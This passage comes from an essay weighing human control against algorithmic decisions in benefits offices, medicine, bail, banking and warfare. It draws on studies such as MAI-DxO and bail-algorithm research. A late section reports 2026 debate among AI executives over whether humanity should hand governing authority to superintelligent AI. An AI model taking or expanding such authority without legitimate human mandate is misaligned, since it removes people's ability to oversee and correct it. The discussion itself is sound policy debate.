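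Appeals help only the individuals who use them. If a fifth of the 693 innocent people appealed and all of them won, 139 would get their money and 554 would not. The office could improve on this by explaining every refusal, offering free help and reopening similar cases whenever someone wins. It could also keep paying people until their hearing, but it would then pay the 180 real fraudsters for longer too and might never recover the money. Appeals also need a judge who can question the rule itself. Dutch parents had a right of appeal for years, but it did little for them while the highest court accepted the all-or-nothing approach.

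An appeal cannot help someone who has already been killed in a strike. An army that audits its past strikes needs reliable information from the places it bombed, and outsiders will trust the results only if the army publishes them.

### Refusing a system

Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm so unreliable that staff must often overrule it. This advice is sound for bad software, but it applies less well to software that is usually right and doesn't account for something rare and important, such as a claimant being in a coma. A few good overrides may be enough to handle those cases.

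The case for refusing to use a system is strongest when nobody can detect its errors in time or repair them afterwards. Software that picks human targets for reasons no officer can examine meets both conditions. An army that refuses it gives up speed and perhaps some accuracy, and must rely on analysts who also make fatal mistakes.

In medicine, refusing to use AI can directly harm patients. The dermatologists could not reliably tell when their AI system was wrong, and it led them to change 23 correct answers to wrong ones. A hospital that rejected the system for that reason would avoid those 23 mistakes but lose the 110 corrections it prompted.

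## What if the machine decides better than people do?

The dermatologists who gained 110 right answers and lost 23 always had the final say. Suppose a hospital learns that its software would do better still if no doctor could overrule it. Overrides then harm patients on average, and a defender of human control has to explain why those patients should bear the cost. The case against insisting on a human runs like this:

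1. People with power over others should decide in whichever way does the least harm and injustice, unless they have a strong reason not to.
2. For some decisions, software alone makes fewer or fairer mistakes than a person does, even a person who has the software's advice.
3. So giving a person the final say in those decisions is wrong, unless human control has some other value that outweighs the extra mistakes.

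A doctor's conscience is no comfort to a patient whose tumour the doctor missed. But Premise 2 is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is much stronger in some fields than in others.

### Microsoft's test of diagnosis

A study published in the journal Science on 22 October 2026, which Microsoft AI discusses in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), compared doctors with a system called MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The doctor or the system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis.

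A language model acts as gatekeeper, holding the full case file and releasing a finding only when someone asks for it. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong line of inquiry. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would have been largely the same.

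MAI-DxO is a single language model that simulates five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to needless expense, and one checks for errors.

The system found the right diagnosis in 83% of the journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). General physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. If that gap held in a real emergency department, the system would correctly diagnose 330 more patients per thousand than physicians would.

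The AI's advantage might not hold in practice. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally send a baffling patient to specialists. The cases were simulations, so the test didn't measure how the diagnoses affected patients. The journal also chooses instructive cases, which makes the 83% a poor guide to performance on common complaints such as a cough. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that the next test will take place in the waiting rooms of a Boston emergency department. There is already some evidence from real patients. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in April by researchers at Harvard Medical School and the same Boston hospital.

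The Microsoft study also weakens the argument that a benefits office should keep a clerk because she can telephone the claimant. MAI-DxO did well largely because it could ask for information missing from the file. A benefits office could similarly have software telephone the claimant about his rent, and the clerk's advantage would then depend on whether she asked better questions.

The Vatican's 2025 note would perhaps allow a hospital to let an AI system diagnose alone, as long as people still chose the treatment. That would capture much of the benefit, but an accepted diagnosis often leaves only one sensible treatment to choose.

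### When a human makes the machine worse

The obvious compromise is to use both, and most laws on human oversight assume that two checks are better than one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this assumption on 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare them, the researchers used a standardised difference, roughly:

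g = (average score of the pair − average score of the better partner alone) ÷ standard deviation

A negative g means that the pair did worse than the better of its two members alone. The overall result was −0.23, but it depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

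Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, human reviewers help least on the tasks where the machine outperforms them most.

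Most of that evidence predates current language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, studied only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. They had AI agents search the literature and extract results from 420 papers, and made small checks themselves. Pairs of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is less certain than the first. The findings also varied so widely that a particular hospital could not use either average to predict its own results.

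These figures are evidence against the usual arrangement, in which software recommends a decision and a person decides the whole case again. They give more support to dividing the work. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. A benefits office might have software check the arithmetic on a claim and a clerk hear the claimant's explanation, rather than have both judge the whole claim.

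A country that insists on human judges or doctors will usually get better decisions if it lets them consult AI than if it bans AI advice altogether.

### Judges and bail

The argument is older than AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the predictions of trained professionals with those of simple formulas, and the formulas nearly always did as well or better. Meehl also gave the classic reason for overruling a formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the prediction. But people see such exceptions far too often, and so overrule formulas when they shouldn't.

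American judges decide every day whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on past cases to predict who would misbehave if released. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, so the researchers made use of the fact that some judges are more lenient than others who receive similar cases. This let them compare defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed with similar ones whom a lenient judge released.

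"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" reports a simulation in which an algorithm making bail decisions could cut crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or jail about two-fifths fewer people without increasing crime. Violent crime also fell, and such gains were possible while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. Judges seemed to treat irrelevant details as informative.

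*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that, on average, the rate of pretrial misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release.

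A court could respond by letting only the best judges overrule the algorithm. This would keep useful human knowledge and discard most of the noise. But somebody would have to rank judges by results, and a judge afraid of losing the power to overrule may stop using it in cases where it matters.

Other evidence from courts is less favourable to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in which judges received risk scores in only some cases. The scores did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and following them automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges made. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, finds that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on real bail and sentencing decisions. It also notes that an algorithm can predict well without predicting better than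 a judge, who may know things about the case that nobody recorded.

Premise 2 is true of some systems and false of others, so whoever wants to remove the human should have to prove it for the system in question. Once they have, requiring a person to check its decisions can do harm.

### Arkin's robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied the argument to war in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He thought that robots, though imperfect, could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and that armies would then have a moral reason to use them.

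He cited a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Many said they would not report a comrade who had killed an innocent person.

Arkin thought a robot could avoid several causes of this conduct. It doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait to be sure that someone is hostile before it fires. It feels no fear, and no desire for revenge when a soldier on its side dies. Soldiers under stress also tend to fit new information into what they already expect, and Arkin hoped that a machine would not. He designed an "ethical governor", a component that would allow a proposed attack only if the laws of war and the army's own rules permitted it and the mission required it.

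Arkin was comparing real soldiers with a robot that did not exist. A governor can apply a rule against shooting civilians only if the robot can tell who is a civilian, and a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer or a policeman. Being calm would also not make up for a robot's outdated records, like those that journalists reported in the Minab strike. Arkin later supported a moratorium on these weapons until they could meet his standard, but not a permanent ban.

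Robots would also let a general carry out a massacre without finding soldiers willing to do it, much as software could let a secret police force work without relying on reluctant clerks.

Arkin's evidence supports giving software the power to block an attack but not to start one, though this is not what he mainly argued for. Nearly all the crimes in the survey involved soldiers doing something they should not have done, and an army could prevent many of these with such software. An officer would still have to decide that someone should die, but the software could stop her if the target turned out to be a hospital. Leo XIV's remark about letting AI models establish "appropriate boundaries" seems to leave room for this. It would not help when an officer hesitated over an attack that a machine would have correctly carried out, but Arkin was not worried about those cases.

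### Accurate about what?

A defender of human control can accept all these results and reply that doing a task accurately is different from choosing the task. The bail algorithms predicted misconduct. A judge must also consider that someone jailed for a month can lose a job and a home, and decide how many harmless people it is right to jail to prevent one robbery. Nobody can find that number in court records, however many there are. Kleinberg and colleagues make a related point when they ask researchers to be clear about which outcomes count.

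Even with an accurate diagnosis, doctors still have to weigh a few more weeks of life against the pain of treatment. Similarly, even if a targeting system identifies enemy fighters perfectly, that doesn't establish that killing a particular fighter is worth the deaths of his neighbours.

This reply holds however large the accuracy gap becomes. MAI-DxO's accuracy could be measured at 83% because the journal had published the correct diagnoses. Nobody can publish the right number of robberies to weigh against one wrongful detention, so nobody can measure how much better a machine is at choosing that number. A future system might reason about such questions better than most people do, as some believers in artificial moral agents expect, but people would have to use their own moral views to judge whether it did.

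However, this argument justifies less than defenders of human control might want. A parliament could decide how to balance liberty against crime, write the answer into law and let software apply it to every defendant. People would have chosen the goal, but no judge would need to look at a case. Another reason to keep judges is that the data leave out some morally important facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) recommends that judges use more individual judgment in such cases, but adds that designers can make algorithms complex enough to handle many special situations. The case for keeping judges weakens as software takes more of these facts into account.

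### Correct but not legitimate

Suppose a hacker breaks into a court's computer and corrects every mistaken verdict. Nobody should obey the new verdicts, even if they are all correct. The hacker had no authority to decide, heard neither side and answers to no one. Legitimacy, the right to make a decision that others have to accept, depends on who decides, how they decide and whom they answer to, as well as on getting the answer right. England keeps juries although nobody has proved that twelve strangers are more accurate than an experienced judge.

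Lawmakers can give software some of this authority. People accept a speeding fine from an automatic camera because a law authorises it, they can see the evidence and they can contest it in court. Legitimacy therefore requires public authorisation, reasons and a hearing. Whether a person must also make each initial decision is a separate question. Leo's rules for civil decisions are similar, since he wants someone to be able to justify and repair such decisions.

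In medicine, legitimacy may even be a reason to follow the machine, because a doctor's authority to treat comes from the patient's consent. If a patient understands the results and prefers the software's diagnosis to the doctor's, a rule that gives the doctor the final decision takes that decision away from the patient.

This reply does not depend on people making fewer mistakes than machines, so a growing accuracy gap does not refute it. But a wider gap does mean that keeping human judges leads to more harm. Voters might accept 24 extra cases of misconduct per thousand releases in order to be judged by a fellow citizen. If the figure were 200, many of them murders, voters could reasonably authorise the algorithm, and its decisions would then have a better claim to legitimacy than those of judges who ignored the vote.

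### One mistake repeated everywhere

Different people make different errors. One loan officer dislikes young men and another distrusts the self-employed, so a borrower whom one bank wrongly refuses can try another. A single model used everywhere makes the same mistake about the same person each time.

Imagine that five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five refuse the same good borrower is tiny:

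0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

Now all five banks adopt the same model, which wrongly refuses only 5% of good borrowers. Each bank has halved its wrongful refusals, but one good borrower in twenty cannot get a loan from any of them, 5,000 times as many as before. Average accuracy, which most of these studies measure, would show only the improvement.

The example makes human decisions look better than they are, because loan officers in the same country often share the same prejudices. Scattered errors are also not always better than uniform ones. Two defendants with identical records may get different results because they came before different judges, which is itself unjust. And a mistake that a model makes everywhere is easier to correct, because engineers can fix the model once, whereas thousands of loan officers would each have to be retrained.

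This reply weakens as machines improve. If the shared model wrongly refused only one good borrower in a million, very few people would be shut out by every bank. Until models are that accurate, regulators can require banks to use different ones, or to offer a human review to anyone several banks have refused. Human review can help even if people make more mistakes than the model, because they make different mistakes.

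### A stricter rule for what nobody can undo

Leo objects most firmly to letting machines make irreversible decisions, and many people who reject his theology would agree that these decisions call for extra care. But extra care doesn't obviously require a human to decide. If a decision is permanent, that seems a reason to give it to whoever is least likely to get it wrong, whether a person or a machine. Doing nothing can also have permanent consequences, since a patient can die because a doctor rejected the right diagnosis, just as a patient can die from the wrong operation.

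Killing in war differs because the army can usually wait and strike later, but it cannot undo a mistaken killing. This supports requiring two approvals for a strike, and a person can be useful as the second approver even if the machine is far more accurate.

Suppose 1,000 innocent people come under suspicion. The software would wrongly select 2% of them, and an officer working alone would wrongly select 10%. If the army attacks only when both agree, and their mistakes are independent, the number of innocent people it selects falls from 20 to 2:

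1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2

Automation bias makes it unlikely that the officer will judge independently of the software. If the officer accepts 80% of the software's mistakes, 16 of the 20 innocent people stay on the list, but an officer five times less accurate than the machine has still saved four lives. The drawback for the army is that the officer also wrongly rejects some real enemies, who are then spared. Vaccaro and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since an officer and a machine together can score worse overall than the machine alone and still make fewer of the mistakes that matter most.

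As software improves, the officer who checks it prevents fewer mistakes. If it wrongly selected one innocent person in a million, she would have almost nobody left to save, and a second program might do the checking better. The practical case for the officer would then largely disappear. Leo's case would be unaffected, because he holds that someone must consider a person before deciding to kill him, whether or not this makes a mistake less likely. Defenders of a permanent ban need that moral claim, because those who rely on machines' mistakes should expect to change their minds if the mistakes stop.

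### Should superintelligent AI make public decisions?

The same argument could apply far beyond diagnosis and bail. If AI became better than people at preventing disasters and running an economy, refusing to hand over those jobs might cause millions of deaths. In November 2026, heads of AI companies began to dispute this publicly.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once cars are safer without human drivers.

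Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. The same month he argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries used them first. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from human ones. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse.

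Executives at other companies objected to a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often publicly advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

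Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question with old arguments for autocracy, which he said might be more efficient but would still be wrong. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from start to finish. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, lists driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software as Amodei's examples of such tasks. Amodei thought automation was clearly desirable in many of these cases, but he would slow or stop some uses, such as letting AI develop its successors without enough supervision.

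Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks are consistent with his denial, since a safety-critical system can complete a task without governing anyone. The economy in his essay is harder to classify as a task, but he presented it as a possibility rather than a plan.

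### Where does a task become government?

Amodei's distinction is useful at the extremes. Designing a drug gives nobody power over anyone else, and regulators can still refuse to approve it. Setting tax rates is plainly an act of government. Bail lies in between, because a single bail decision has a beginning and an end, like any task, but also uses the state's power to lock someone up. A system that made a million bail decisions would have set much of the country's policy on crime.

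The line can also move without anyone deciding to move it. A cabinet might ask a superintelligent adviser for a budget, find it excellent, and adopt the next one with fewer changes. After ten years the ministers might sign whatever budget it produces. The SCHUFA judgment treated a score that a bank always followed as the decision itself. By that reasoning, the adviser would then be governing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears a world whose finance and politics people no longer understand. Amodei complained that his rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. His complaint is partly right here, because every company that sells a better adviser makes this drift more likely.

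It would also be hard to know whether the adviser governed better, because most budgets, unlike diagnoses, have no right answer. Ministers could check whether growth or life expectancy rose, but they would have to decide which of these to value. They might also be unable to tell when the adviser was right, like the people who could not tell when the AI was right about hotel reviews.

Voters might legitimately give a superintelligent system a limited mandate, as democracies already do with unelected experts such as central bankers. But a central bank is tolerable because a parliament can change its mandate or dismiss its governor. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A vote to hand over government permanently has the same defect, even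 if the new ruler is perfect, and it would also bind people not yet born.

### How close is Leo XIV to the AI executives?

Leo and all three executives say that people should remain in charge of society. Amodei's stated reason is perhaps the closest to Leo's. Both allow that a machine might be more efficient or consistent, but say that this would not give it the right to rule. Wang and Altman speak of human agency, which is compatible with Leo's view, but they do not specify whose. Leo would want to know how much of that agency belongs to the companies.

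Leo and Amodei disagree about individual decisions. Leo judges these by what happens to the person, and forbids delegating them to a machine when life, freedom or the use of force is at stake. Amodei judges them by whether the machine governs or completes a task. A strike on one person is a task, so Amodei's distinction alone would not forbid a machine to carry it out, and his remark about autonomous weapons suggests that he would accept this in some circumstances. Leo would not, even if the enemy had such weapons first. They have little to disagree about on drugs and software. Leo's rule also does not clearly apply to a self-driving car, which can kill someone but does not judge that anyone deserves to die.

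Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that in Genesis God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". If dominion is a trust from God, people may not be entitled to give it away, however capable the recipient. But trustees can employ experts and usually should. On this reading, the verse forbids giving machines final authority but doesn't specify which jobs they may do.
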